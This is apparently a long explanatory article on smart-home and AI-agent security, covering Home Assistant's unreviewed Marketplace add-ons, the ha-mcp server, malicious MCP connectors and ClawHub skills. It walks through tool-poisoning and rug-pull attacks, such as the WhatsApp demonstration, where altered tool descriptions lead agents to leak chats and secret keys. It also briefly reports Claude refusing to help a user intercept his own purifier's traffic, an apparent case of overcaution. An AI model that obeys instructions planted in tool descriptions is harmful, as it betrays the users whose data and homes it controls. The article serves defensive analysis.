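Azdoufal can now drive his Romo with a PlayStation or Xbox controller, as he wanted. The benefit is small, but he paid for the vacuum, and there is no obvious reason the manufacturer's app should be the only way to steer it. The team members in the warehouse had similar fun with the robot dog. One of them built a controller that took orders in ordinary language, such as to walk forward or do push-ups. Someone who can't easily use a phone's touchscreen could need a different kind of controller.

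Checking ownership preserves all of this. In the example, a server with proper authorization refuses Ana's request for Ben's vacuum but still lets her homemade app operate her own. A manufacturer could instead respond to a scare by blocking every app except its own, which would protect Ben but stop Ana's app from working. After DJI's second fix, the tool Azdoufal had used in his demonstration could not find even his own vacuum. But that tool requested everyone's data, and his gamepad still worked when The Verge published its report.

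The public benefited too, because the flaw existed whether or not a well-meaning person found it. Azdoufal posted his discoveries on X as he made them instead of following the usual rules, under which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it. He argues that following those rules would have left the vacuums exposed for longer, but posting early can also alert people with worse intentions before the flaw is fixed. DJI believed, or at least claimed, that it had already solved the problem, and it admitted that it completed the repair only after The Verge had shown that the vacuums were still reachable.

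DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that Azdoufal shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his findings. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher, but did not name him or say which finding the money was for. DJI had promised Finisterre the same amount in 2017. According to DroneXL, it then sent him a contract that lawyers considered unsignable and threatened him with a US law against computer crime. Manufacturers will probably hear from more amateurs like Azdoufal as models improve, but amateurs who expect a lawsuit have good reason not to report what they find.

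The copy of the app that Azdoufal shared with Dambricourt was read-only, a sensible use of least privilege that let it show the camera but not drive the vacuum. Dambricourt was still giving a stranger's software access to a camera in his home, and had little besides Azdoufal's word that nobody else was watching. As a technology executive, he could at least have read the code first, which most owners who download a connector cannot do.

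## Home Assistant's unreviewed community add-ons

When Home Assistant does not officially support a device, somebody has often written a *community integration*, a connector that its author publishes on GitHub without submitting it to the project for review. Turner (2024), in *HACS*, gives the usual reasons for not submitting an integration. The service may exist in only one country, or the code may be unfinished or duplicate an official integration. Some integrations also take their data from web pages, which the project does not allow in official ones.

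For years, most owners installed community add-ons through HACS, the Home Assistant Community Store, which they first had to install themselves. Release 2026.11 made the store part of Home Assistant and renamed it the Marketplace. The store is now much easier to reach, but its code is still unreviewed.

### What an installed integration can reach

An integration is a folder of Python files. Home Assistant loads these files into the same process as its own code, with the same rights. It does not run them in a sandbox (a restricted environment in which a program can reach only what its user allows).

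The integration can therefore read and operate every entity in the house, including those the owner never exposed to an assistant. It can also contact other devices on the home network and servers on the internet. Home Assistant's configuration folder, which the integration can read, stores other integrations' passwords and tokens unencrypted, so the developer of a lamp integration could use it to collect the credentials for the front-door lock.

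Many installations run Home Assistant in a container, which separates it to some extent from the rest of the computer. But a community integration runs inside the same container as the tokens and the connections to the devices. The Chinese news site ITHome reports that Home Assistant warns in its Marketplace documentation of access to devices, personal data and the system it runs on.

In the Home Assistant forum thread *What's the security concept for third party integrations?*, a user asked whether an integration could send unlock commands to well-known lock brands at 9 p.m. Another user replied that it could, and that the only barrier was "the ability to read the code (and community trust)". That user thought thieves would gain little because they wouldn't know where the house was, but someone else pointed out that the code might be able to send them the home's coordinates.

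The Marketplace also offers three other kinds of content, which run in different places:

| Type | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | In Home Assistant's process | Everything Home Assistant can reach |
| Dashboard card | In the browser of whoever opens the dashboard | Whatever that person's account can read or operate |
| Template | In Home Assistant's template engine | Device states, when something in the house uses the template |
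| Theme | In the browser | Colours and fonts |

An integration can be unsafe even when its author means no harm. In January 2021, Home Assistant disclosed that several popular community integrations, including HACS itself, let anyone who could reach the installation read its files without logging in. The integrations served files to the browser without checking that the requested file was in their own folder. People wrote that code before language models were useful for programming, so this kind of flaw is not specific to AI-written code.

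### What official integrations have to pass

Official integrations run in the same process as community add-ons, with the same rights and without isolation, but reviewers have examined their code first. According to Home Assistant's *Core integration summary*, these reviewers include the project's own employees.

Home Assistant's *Quality scale* requires every new official integration to reach at least the bronze tier, which means having basic documentation, set-up through the ordinary settings pages and automated tests of that set-up. Some start higher, such as a connector for SolarEdge solar inverters, one of the 15 integrations added in October 2026, which launched at platinum, the top tier, according to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026).

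Bronze is a standard for code quality and ease of use, not a security audit. Many official integrations leave communication with the device to a separate Python library, and a participant in the forum thread *How do 3rd party apps get approved for App Store* was not sure that anybody checks those libraries when they change. Still, a reviewer who reads an official integration has a fair chance of noticing if it sends the lock's password to an unfamiliar server, while a community integration may have no reviewer.

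### From HACS to the Marketplace

Owners who already used HACS did not have to do anything in November. Home Assistant took over their add-ons at the first start and removed HACS. AppDaemon apps and Python scripts still work but no longer receive updates, according to TuttoTech's *Home Assistant 2026.11* (2026), so a security flaw in one of these apps or scripts will remain until the owner replaces the file by hand.

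For everyone else, the new store removes most of the obstacles. It is on the settings page from the start, and the regular catalogue no longer requires a GitHub account. TecnoAndroid's *Home Assistant 2026.11 integra HACS nel nuovo Marketplace* reports that owners can set up a newly downloaded integration without restarting first. Updates appear in the same list as those for Home Assistant itself.

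Owners must accept a notice about the risks of community code before they can install or update anything. According to Digital Magazin's *HACS soll Marketplace in Home Assistant werden*, which describes the pre-release code and documentation, the notice appears once per person and only administrators can use the store. An owner who accepts it when installing a weather card will therefore not see it again when installing an integration for the door lock.

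Home Assistant also logs a warning for each community integration it loads. A log in the forum thread *Can't upgrade past 2025.10.4* includes the warning that HACS "has not been tested by Home Assistant" and "might cause stability problems". The warning does not mention security, and few owners read the log unless something has broken.

The project has been open about the lack of review. mobiFlip reports that it still neither checks nor officially supports community add-ons, and ifun.de's *Home Assistant 2026.11* adds that a listing in the built-in catalogue does not guarantee quality. Many owners will probably assume that it does, since the store is now part of software they trust and the updates come through the same page. openHAB, another open-source smart-home system, marks the add-ons it has reviewed. Its *Announcing the Community Marketplace* tells users to look for the project's name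 and a "verified" check mark.

TuttoTech reports that the Marketplace checks some things more strictly before installation than HACS did and does not run arbitrary scripts to download an add-on. But Digital Magazin notes that it has no signatures or checksums, which would let Home Assistant detect files altered after publication. Authors still submit new add-ons to the same GitHub list as before, according to mobiFlip's *Home Assistant integriert HACS als Marketplace* (2026).

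Home Assistant can also remove a dangerous add-on automatically. It fetches the catalogue at start-up and every six hours, and if the maintainers have marked an add-on as "critical", it uninstalls the add-on at once and restarts. This can limit the damage across many houses, but only after somebody has recognised the danger, and it can't retrieve a password that the add-on has already sent away.

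### Why the project stopped reviewing most newcomers

Home Assistant began sending most new integrations to the Marketplace on 1 December 2026 because of a backlog of contributions awaiting review. SmartDomotica.it's *Home Assistant, stop alle nuove integrazioni nel Core* quotes the project as saying, "The simple truth is we can't keep up." Most of the backlog was new integrations, and some authors had waited months.

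The project will now invite integrations that many people use, that support brands it wants to include, or that come from its partners. mobiFlip reports that nobody can apply, but SmartDomotica.it reports that brands and partners may still ask. Existing official integrations stay and continue to receive fixes.

Home Assistant has a good reason to leave community add-ons unreviewed. A volunteer who spends an evening reviewing an integration for a fridge purifier can't spend that time on the code that every house uses, and a rushed review of everything could be worse than a careful review of the most popular part. The policy also lets developers publish fixes the same day instead of waiting for the next monthly release.

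Owners of new devices will now mostly run unreviewed code. The November release still added 38 official integrations, but most later ones will presumably start in the Marketplace, and the least popular may never leave it. Until an integration has enough users for an invitation, it runs unreviewed, so the first people to install it bear most of the risk.

For now, when Home Assistant detects a new device on the network, it suggests only official integrations. Community authors would like theirs to be suggested too. If the Marketplace gains this feature, Home Assistant will be recommending code that nobody has checked.

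### ha-mcp: an agent that can rebuild the installation

Many community integrations connect a single product, but ha-mcp connects an agent to the whole of Home Assistant. Its developers call it "The Unofficial and Awesome Home Assistant MCP Server". Socket's *ha-mcp* lists a version with more than 95 tools and about 70,000 downloads a week. The download count includes repeated and automatic downloads, so probably far fewer homes use it.

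An owner can install the add-on from the Marketplace's default catalogue, according to PyPI's *ha mcp*. It then runs inside Home Assistant's process. Set-up involves providing an administrator's access token, according to Glama's *Home Assistant MCP Server*, and PyPI warns that a leaked long-lived token of this kind works from anywhere.

Its users include non-experts. ID.nl's *Codex in Home Assistant*, a guide in a Dutch consumer magazine, shows readers who know the basics how to connect OpenAI's coding agent, which can then investigate problems, make changes and check the results. harry189's copy of the project's documentation, *Home Assistant MCP Server*, gives examples such as adding the coffee maker to a morning routine or finding out why a motion sensor's automation doesn't work. The built-in MCP server could do little of this when those instructions were written, but it gained wider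 access in November.

The tools differ greatly in how much harm one wrong call can do. This table groups them and applies them to the house with the lamps, boiler, lock and camera:

| Group | Examples | One wrong call |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | States, history, logs, camera images | Sends a picture of the living room to the model |
| Switching devices | Any action, or many devices at once | Turns off the boiler along with the lamps |
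| Rewriting configuration | Automations, scripts, dashboards, entities | Removes the rule that keeps the pipes from freezing |
| Restarting | Reload or restart Home Assistant | Interrupts the automations while nobody is at home |
| Installing | Community add-ons, apps, ha-mcp's own extra component | Puts a stranger's code into Home Assistant's process |

A tool that only reads data changes nothing in the house. The documentation's promise that smart-home data "stays on your network" is true of the server, but if the agent is Claude or ChatGPT, the result of each call goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, because the model needs it to write an answer. As with the built-in server, a planted instruction could make an agent with email access email the result to someone else.

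**Switching.** With the bulk tool, one misunderstanding can affect many devices. If the owner says "turn everything off, we're leaving" in January, a model may reasonably include the boiler. The owner could easily miss that if one approval request covers the whole group.

An automation changed through ha-mcp stays in effect after the conversation ends, as it does with Google's Home MCP. If the owner asks for the heating to start later at weekends, the model might save the new rule without the old condition that protects the house from frost. Home Assistant would accept the rule because it is valid, and the mistake would have no effect until the first cold night. An attacker could use the same tool to add a rule that unlocks the door at a set time. ha-mcp automatically backs up its edits, but the backups help only once the owner knows that something has changed.

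Automations do not run while Home Assistant restarts, so a rule set for seven o'clock is skipped if the restart covers that minute. This usually matters little, but a restart is more serious if an earlier edit has broken something, because the fault may appear only then and the owner could lose remote access.

**Installing.** This is the most dangerous group, because the new code can run without the model. If an agent follows a planted instruction to install a malicious integration, the integration gets all of Home Assistant's rights and stays installed after the agent is disconnected. The Marketplace's two barriers may not help, because ha-mcp acts as an administrator and an owner who installed it from the Marketplace has already accepted the risk notice. Agents do sometimes pick bad software. *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes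 tests in which Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a malicious MCP server.

ha-mcp includes controls that can limit these risks. Owners can make the server read-only or switch off individual tools. The tools that edit files are still in beta, work only in certain folders, and require an extra component and a setting to enable them. Owners can also require approval depending on what a call contains, for example whenever it concerns a lock. On this point the unofficial server is better than the official one, whose Call action tool covers the lamps and the lock with a single permission.

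These limits can fail if the code that enforces them is flawed. According to the documentation, a contributor privately reported a flaw in the ha-mcp feature that lets a model supply short Python programs for editing the configuration. ha-mcp ran these programs in a sandbox but did not properly check which functions they could call. The acknowledgments on the same page include Claude Code, but this does not show that Claude wrote the faulty part.

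### What owners gain from open add-ons

Tom's Hardware's *Dev hacks Coway air purifier to cut it off from the cloud* describes how Scott J. Goldman wanted his Coway air purifier, a model since discontinued, to switch on with his "Good Night" scene. Home Assistant didn't officially support the purifier, so he used a community integration that signed in to Coway's cloud. The integration broke once or twice a year, when Coway changed its web pages or its servers failed. Coway then banned his account because he was running an old version, and he couldn't control the purifier remotely for weeks.

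He built and published a replacement, coway-local, that controls the purifier from his own Home Assistant server. Claude refused to help him intercept the purifier's traffic, but ChatGPT wrote the network rules. Another model, which he does not name, worked out the Bluetooth set-up in about 20 minutes. He thought that job would have taken him hours or days.

His purifier can now keep working even if Coway stops supporting it. However, his method relied on a weakness in how the purifier verifies servers. He used it on his own device, but an intruder on the home network could try the same method while someone is setting up one of these purifiers.

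Manufacturers can also change the terms after the sale. Hackaday's *Samsung’s SmartThings API Terminates Free Access* (2026) reports that from October 2026 private users would have to pay $4.99 a month for outside software to reach Samsung's smart-home service, a change that affects some Home Assistant installations. A community add-on can avoid the fee only if somebody finds a way for it to control the device locally.

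The other argument for open add-ons is that anyone can read their code. A stranger could examine ha-mcp and report its faulty sandbox, whereas no Romo owner could inspect DJI's server, which lacked an ownership check. If an author loses interest, somebody else can copy the code and repair it. Openness helps most with popular projects. Nobody but the author may ever have read the code of an integration with thirty users, and an owner who can't program depends on others to check it. Even a programmer is unlikely to reread the code of a server with more than 95 tools at every update.

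ITHome reports that Home Assistant advises owners to check a community add-on's author, the date of its last update, and what other users think of it. These checks are a sensible way to spot abandoned projects, but they are less useful for judging security, since an add-on with an active author and happy users can still have vulnerabilities.

### Add-ons that models write

Goldman is a developer, but people who have never written an integration can get the same help. They can describe the device, have a model write the code, and publish the result the same evening. If it works, other owners of the device will find it useful.

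Home Assistant does not try to keep models out of its own code. Its core repository has contained a 784-line file of instructions for coding agents on how to build, test and review integrations. For an official integration, a human reviewer can still catch the agent's mistakes. Press reports on the Marketplace and on the December policy mention no rule that bans AI-written add-ons or requires authors to label them. A ban would be hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell generated code from other code, and it would exclude careful authors who test what a model gives them.

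Several studies from 2025 measured how secure model-written code is. They used different designs, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Study | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode, *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* | Complete 80 short pieces of code, each with a secure and an insecure solution; more than 100 models | 45% of the solutions contained a known weakness |
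| Vero and colleagues, *BaxBench* | Write the server side of small web applications; 392 tasks | Researchers could exploit about half of the programs that worked |
| Zhao and colleagues, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* | Add a feature to an existing open-source project; 200 tasks | With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of solutions worked and 10.5% were secure |

Veracode sells tools that search code for flaws, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. It also relied on automatic analysis, which can report weaknesses that nobody could exploit. *BaxBench* is stronger evidence because it ran attacks against the finished programs. Zhao and colleagues used the tasks closest to real work, but they chose ones in which human programmers had already introduced a vulnerability. Their 10.5% figure therefore applies to unusually difficult cases and does not show that models do worse than people.

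All three studies found that a program can work and still be insecure. This is the main danger for an owner who tests an integration only by switching the lamp on and off. The models in these studies are more than a year old. Newer ones generally write better code, but new tests are needed to measure how much safer it is.

None of the three studies tested device integrations. Many integrations only send requests to a lamp or a manufacturer's server, so they can't have some of the flaws that *BaxBench* found in programs that accept requests from strangers. An MCP server such as ha-mcp does accept requests, so it is more like the programs in that study. An integration may also hold the password for the front door, so a leak could do harm that a leak from a test application can't. To find out how large the problem is, researchers would have to sample Marketplace integrations, establish which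 ones a model wrote, and count the exploitable flaws in those and in the rest.

There is little evidence from Home Assistant itself. SmartDomotica.it relays user reports that fake AI-made integrations that ask for login details have already appeared, but it gives no number or example. skills.sh's *home-assistant-custom-integration* (2026) shows an automated audit, by the security company Snyk, of instructions that teach agents to write integrations. The audit found a medium risk because the example code fetches data from any address the user enters. This is a weak finding, since most integrations for local devices have to do something similar.

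Asking a second model to review the code may help, but that model can be misled too. Snyk also gave a medium rating to skills.sh's *ha-integration-reviewer* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that check integrations. The agent downloads the review rules from GitHub as it works, so anyone who altered those pages could influence its verdict. The rules are Home Assistant's own, though, and an outsider can't easily change them.

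### Who is answerable

An update to a free integration could turn off the boiler in January and cause the pipes to burst. The integration's licence probably excludes any warranty, as ha-mcp's does, and Home Assistant tells owners that they use community add-ons at their own risk.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will not usually change this. It requires manufacturers of connected devices and software to build them securely and repair vulnerabilities, with most duties due to apply from December 2027. But it covers only products supplied commercially. A hobbyist who publishes a free integration without seeking a profit is outside the Act, even if they accept donations. ha-mcp's documentation lists several financial supporters, but such modest sums should not make its authors manufacturers under the Act.

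The Act may apply to a company that publishes a free integration to help sell its lamps, because the integration is part of its business. It may also apply to authors who charge for extra features or require users' personal data in return for the integration.

Running the Marketplace probably does not make Home Assistant responsible for each add-on. According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation but are not binding, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market. The Open Home Foundation may, because of Home Assistant itself, fall into a separate category for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Such an organisation must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it can't be fined under the Act and does not have to vet other people's integrations.

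The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so if a defective program damages someone's home, they can claim compensation without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it too exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. National law can still hold an author liable for deliberate harm, and in some countries for serious carelessness. However, the owner would first have to identify the author, who may be known only by a GitHub name and live on another continent.

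These exemptions exist because most hobbyists would stop publishing if they had to meet a manufacturer's obligations, and people like Goldman would have to keep their repairs to themselves. But the owner of the flooded house then has to pay for the damage, unless the home insurance covers damage from a boiler that correctly followed the software's commands.

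## Connectors that become malicious after approval

Most developers of unreviewed add-ons introduce flaws only by mistake, but some deliberately build malicious connectors. Some of these do nothing harmful until users have installed and approved them. A user normally approves a connector once, but its developer can later change the code or the descriptions that the model reads.

Criminals have used malicious connectors to take emails, passwords and access tokens, and researchers have used one to take WhatsApp messages. None of these cases involved a lock or a heater, so they are only indirect evidence of the risk to a house.

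### An email connector with a hidden recipient

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025 somebody published postmark-mcp, an MCP server for Postmark, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to the security company Koi, which exposed the package, its author had copied the code of Postmark's real server from GitHub and kept the name. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had never published its own server on npm before the incident.

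The copy worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied outgoing emails to the author. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The developer built up this connector's record of 15 versions in about two days, although Koi presents it as a long record of good behaviour and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. A high version number is therefore poor evidence that anyone has used a connector for long.

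The amount of stolen email is unknown. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, some of which must have been of the harmless versions. Koi also slightly overstated the leak when it said that the connector copied every email, because in the code that Snyk published, the tool for ordinary emails adds the extra recipient but the tool for emails built from a template does not.

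The agent could not have noticed the theft, because of the order in which things happened:

1. The model wrote a tool call with a recipient, a subject and a text. The tool's schema had no blind-copy field.
2. The application could show this call to the user, who saw nothing wrong and approved it.
3. The connector added the hidden recipient and passed the email to Postmark, which sent both copies.
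4. The connector reported success to the model, naming only the intended recipient and the subject.

Reading every confirmation request would not have prevented the theft. Limiting the connector's permissions would not have helped much either, because it needed permission to send email. Snyk advised companies to block the author's domain on their networks, but this probably would not have stopped the copies, which were sent from Postmark's servers. Its advice to search the email logs for the hidden recipient was more useful.

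When Koi contacted the author, the package disappeared from npm, but the copies that people had already installed kept running.

Checking the author's identity would have exposed this impostor, but it does not protect users when somebody takes over an honest author's account. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes what was probably such a takeover. An attacker published three malicious versions of a memory plug-in for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that can also connect to Google Home. The attacker used an account that had published the genuine versions, but did not go through the project's normal release process. The malware searched for credentials and exposed users' prompts. If someone runs a home through such an agent, their prompts may well reveal when the home is empty.

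### A description that changed on the second launch

An attacker can also leave the connector's code alone and change only the text that the model reads. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). In one experiment, the description of a tool for adding two numbers made Cursor, an AI programming tool, read secret keys from the user's computer and send them along with the numbers. Cursor asked for confirmation but did not show the full input, so the user could not see the keys.

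The researchers also named two refinements. In a *rug pull*, the server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. In *shadowing*, one tool's description changes how the model uses a tool from another connector. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined the two.

The researchers connected Cursor to a trustworthy WhatsApp connector and to one of their own, which offered a fact of the day. Their connector had a harmless description when it was installed, but from its second launch onwards it supplied a new one with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. Cursor did not tell the user that the description had changed.

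The model read the descriptions from both connectors as one text. When the user later asked it to send a message, it sent the message to the attackers' number instead and attached the chats it had already fetched. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the chats, because the agent was reading them through the user's account. The attack did not require anyone to call the fact-of-the-day tool, and the connector behind that tool had no access to WhatsApp, so running the connector in a sandbox would not have prevented the theft.

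Unlike in the postmark-mcp case, the confirmation request here contained evidence of the theft. It showed the changed phone number, but most people know their contacts by name and might not notice the change. It also showed the beginning of the message, but users had to scroll right to see the stolen chats.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed their connector and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. This attack also worked, and the agent leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers found it somewhat harder to carry out. They suspect that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, someone who writes a connector can steer an agent more easily than a stranger who sends a calendar invitation.

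Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks and did not report how often they succeeded. The tests date from April 2025, and newer models may be less likely to follow the same instructions. But the choice of model does not affect whether an application notifies its user that a description has changed.

Its remedies are to show users the full descriptions, put barriers between connectors, and *pin* each connector, so that the application accepts only the version the user approved. Pinning has to cover the descriptions as well as the code. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the same program supplied a harmless description on its first launch and a malicious one on its second, without an update. An application could catch this by storing a fingerprint of each description and checking it at every launch.

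### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw users extend their agent with *skills*, which they can find in ClawHub, a public registry. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions for the agent and, often, scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a skill runs in the agent's existing session, with the agent's access to files, the network and credentials. Most of this access is not declared in a form that a user could check before installing the skill.

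Early in 2026, publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Attackers exploited this almost immediately. In the largest campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, they wrote on the skills' pages that users first had to install another program, which was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. They also gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings.

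Koi (2026) examined every skill on ClawHub, published its results at the start of February and updated them on 16 February. *ClawdPwned* is a separate audit from about the same stage of the registry's growth. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a much larger study, which counted only skills whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a figure from its competitor Bitdefender.

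| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857, the whole registry | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, update | More than 10,700 | 824 | Just under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49, "likely" | 2% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380, from several registries | 157 | 0.2% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Skills from the first few weeks | Not stated as a number | About 17% |

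The shares differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because the audits measured different things. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to one campaign, and many were copies of each other with random letters at the end of the name. These copies inflate the total without adding new kinds of attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that another company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, more than Koi found eleven days later. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had removed by the time of Koi's count.

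These shares don't measure the probability that a given owner installs a malicious skill. That risk is lower for an owner who picks a well-known skill and types its name correctly, and it may be higher for one who trusts the ratings.

### What the scanners missed

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus products, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. It removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Filler made one skill's file too large for many scanners to process. Two others used a fake requirement to lead users to malware, much as ClawHavoc had, and one of these had passed the automatic check.

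A fourth skill, money-radar, most closely resembles postmark-mcp. It offered financial advice, but before every answer it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill's files, so a scanner that had already approved those files would have had nothing new to examine.

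Unit 42 reported all five, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub added a third scanner, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) had confirmed 76 malicious skills, eight of which were still available to install when the paper appeared.

Using more scanners does not necessarily give a clearer answer. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on the 61,990 skills that all three covered. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. User feedback can't settle many of these disagreements, because 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

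The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports on a campaign in which attackers copied well-known skills for programming agents and added malware to the copies. On 26 November 2026 researchers counted 487 affected code repositories. One infected skill was still in a public directory, where three automated security services had passed it.

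### Device skills on ClawHub

Koi names the first 341 malicious skills it reported, and none is for a smart home. They are advertised as tools for cryptocurrency, downloading YouTube videos, checking share prices and accessing Google Workspace. The five skills that Unit 42 describes and the examples that *ClawdPwned* names do not control devices either. Koi later added more skills but gives only some of the new categories and no full list, so a malicious device skill could be among them.

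ClawHub offers skills for smart homes, and its security pages on them are mixed. Its page *Openclaw Homeassistant* lists 16 findings for a skill that connects OpenClaw to Home Assistant. The skill can call any Home Assistant service in the device classes the owner allows, and it can trigger events that start automations. Its instructions tell owners to enter a long-lived access token without warning them how much that token can do. Several of the findings concern the same few functions, so they are not 16 separate flaws, and ClawHub considers the skill consistent with its stated purpose.

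The ClawHub skill *Workswith Claw* is more worrying. It works out who is at home and which rooms are in use, and it can write permanent automations. According to its documentation, all data stays local, but its code can send what the owner says and details about the home to outside language models. All 64 antivirus products that checked it classified it as clean. Antivirus software looks for known malware and does not check whether a connector has too much information about a home.

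A third skill, ClawHub's *Homeassistant*, is labeled "suspicious". It relies on a control program that is missing from the package, and it stores the access token in plain text. The developer may have forgotten to include the program, but an owner who searches for it elsewhere could install malware, which is roughly how ClawHavoc reached its victims.

### What would carry over to a lock or a heater

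The mechanisms in these cases do not depend on email or WhatsApp, and they suggest three ways a connector could do harm in a house. All three are inferences, and none has a documented victim.

Suppose an owner installs a lock connector that works well, and an update later changes its code to make it malicious. When the model asks it to lock the front door, the connector could leave the door unlocked and report that it is locked. The model would repeat this to the owner, because the connector's report is its only evidence. The owner could discover the problem by checking the manufacturer's app or trying the handle.

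The connector could also work correctly while sending its author a record of each time the door opens. This is the closest equivalent of postmark-mcp, and it would be the hardest to notice because the door would behave normally.

If a connector's description is changed after approval, it could influence an agent that controls the house, even if the connector itself has no access to the house. For example, a poisoned description from a recipe connector could make the model set the thermostat to 9 degrees when the owner asked for 19, or try to unlock the door when the owner asked only for the hall lamp. The limits on the home connector still apply, so Google's server would refuse to unlock the door, but they do not prevent a wrong temperature on a thermostat that the agent may adjust.

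**A stolen token.** A malicious skill can put a home's devices at risk even if it has nothing to do with them. One of the skills Koi found, disguised as a weather tool, read OpenClaw's file of secrets and sent it to an outside address. If an owner keeps a Home Assistant token in that file, a thief could use the token without going through the agent, as long as the installation is reachable from the internet. This is probably the most realistic of the three dangers, because criminals already steal such files in bulk and would get the token with them.

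| Safeguard | Changed code | Changed description | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | No help, since the request looks correct | Helps if the owner reads the device and the value | No help |
| Sandbox | Limited help, since the connector needs the lock to do its job | No help | Helps if it keeps the skill away from the token |
| Pinning | Helps until the owner accepts the bad update | Helps if it covers descriptions | No help if the skill was malicious from the start |
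| Account without rights to the lock | Protects the lock, but the owner can't use the connector for it | Protects the lock | Protects the lock |

There are also reasons to expect fewer attacks on devices than on data. Criminals can use a stolen password from another continent, but to use an unlocked door they must know the address and be able to get there. Turning off someone's heating earns an attacker nothing unless they demand payment to turn it back on. People also notice an open door or a cold radiator, but not a hidden recipient on an email.

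Physical damage, such as a burst pipe, can be harder to fix than a compromised token, which can be replaced. A device's own protections, such as a lock's PIN requirement or a boiler's mechanical safety valve, still work against ordinary commands from a malicious connector.

### The gaps in MCP

The NSA (2026) wrote its guidance on MCP, released on 20 May, for organisations that use the protocol for sensitive work. The guidance does not discuss homes, but several of the gaps it lists are easy to recognise there.

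Authorization is optional, and a home connector without it accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. On many home networks, that includes every guest with the Wi-Fi password. The problem is practical enough that ClawHub advises owners using the Workswith Claw skill to set a non-empty key and keep the service away from the rest of the network.

MCP also has no way for client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. A role could, for example, let an agent read every temperature but not operate any locks. Developers can limit the scope of access tokens, but each has to decide whether to do so. In an example from the NSA, users granted GitHub's MCP server blanket access, and a malicious tool could then copy text from private projects into public ones. An administrator's token for Home Assistant also gives blanket access.

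The protocol recommends, but does not require, that tokens expire and that services replace them regularly. Deleting a malicious connector therefore does not necessarily end its access, because its author may still hold a valid token. Revoking the token is a separate step that is easy to forget.

The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can frequently gain new functions or reach new data without the user's renewed consent. Home Assistant openly allows this by exposing tools "added later" by default, and the WhatsApp demonstration shows how an attacker can exploit it.

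If two connectors both offer a tool called "set temperature", the application may have no strict rule for choosing between them and may send the call to the wrong one. The NSA describes cases in which attackers used a matching name to get their own code loaded. In a home, two connectors could also share a tool name by accident, for instance one for the boiler and one for the oven.

Many implementations keep few logs or none. If a command leads to a burst pipe, the owner will want to know which agent sent it, through which connector and in response to what. A log that the connector writes itself is of little use if the connector is malicious. The log entries of postmark-mcp, for example, listed the intended recipient and the subject but omitted the hidden recipient. A record kept in the device, the hub or the manufacturer's account is harder for a malicious connector to falsify.

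### What a newer version can fix

The NSA based its list on the version of MCP dated 25 November 2025. It is unclear how many of the gaps the 28 July 2026 version closes, so the list is not a reliable description of the current protocol. At least the gap in consent remains, because MCP's 2026 documentation still only recommends asking the user before sensitive operations.

MCP's developers could close several of the other gaps, but not all of them, by changing the standard. They could require sign-in, set a maximum life for tokens, or require applications to ask for approval again when a description changes. But TechInformed points out that, according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce consent, privacy or the safety of tools. No rule about message format would have stopped postmark-mcp, because its messages were valid. A better standard also wouldn't fix a connector that was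 written for the old version and is no longer maintained.

### The NSA's advice in a household

The guidance assumes readers with a security team. Some of its recommendations still work in a house, at least in a simpler form.

| Recommendation | What a household can do | What takes trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Choose maintained connectors and audit the code | Follow the link on the manufacturer's own website, and check the date of the last update | Reading the code |
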